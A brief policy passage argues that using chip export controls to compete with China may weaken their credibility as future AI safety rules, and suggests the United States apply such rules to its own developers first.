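Using chip controls to compete with China could also make it harder to use them for safety later. China's commerce ministry already accuses the United States of seeking a "monopoly over computing power", and it would have reason to suspect the same motive behind a safety rule. The United States could make such a rule more credible by applying it to American developers first.
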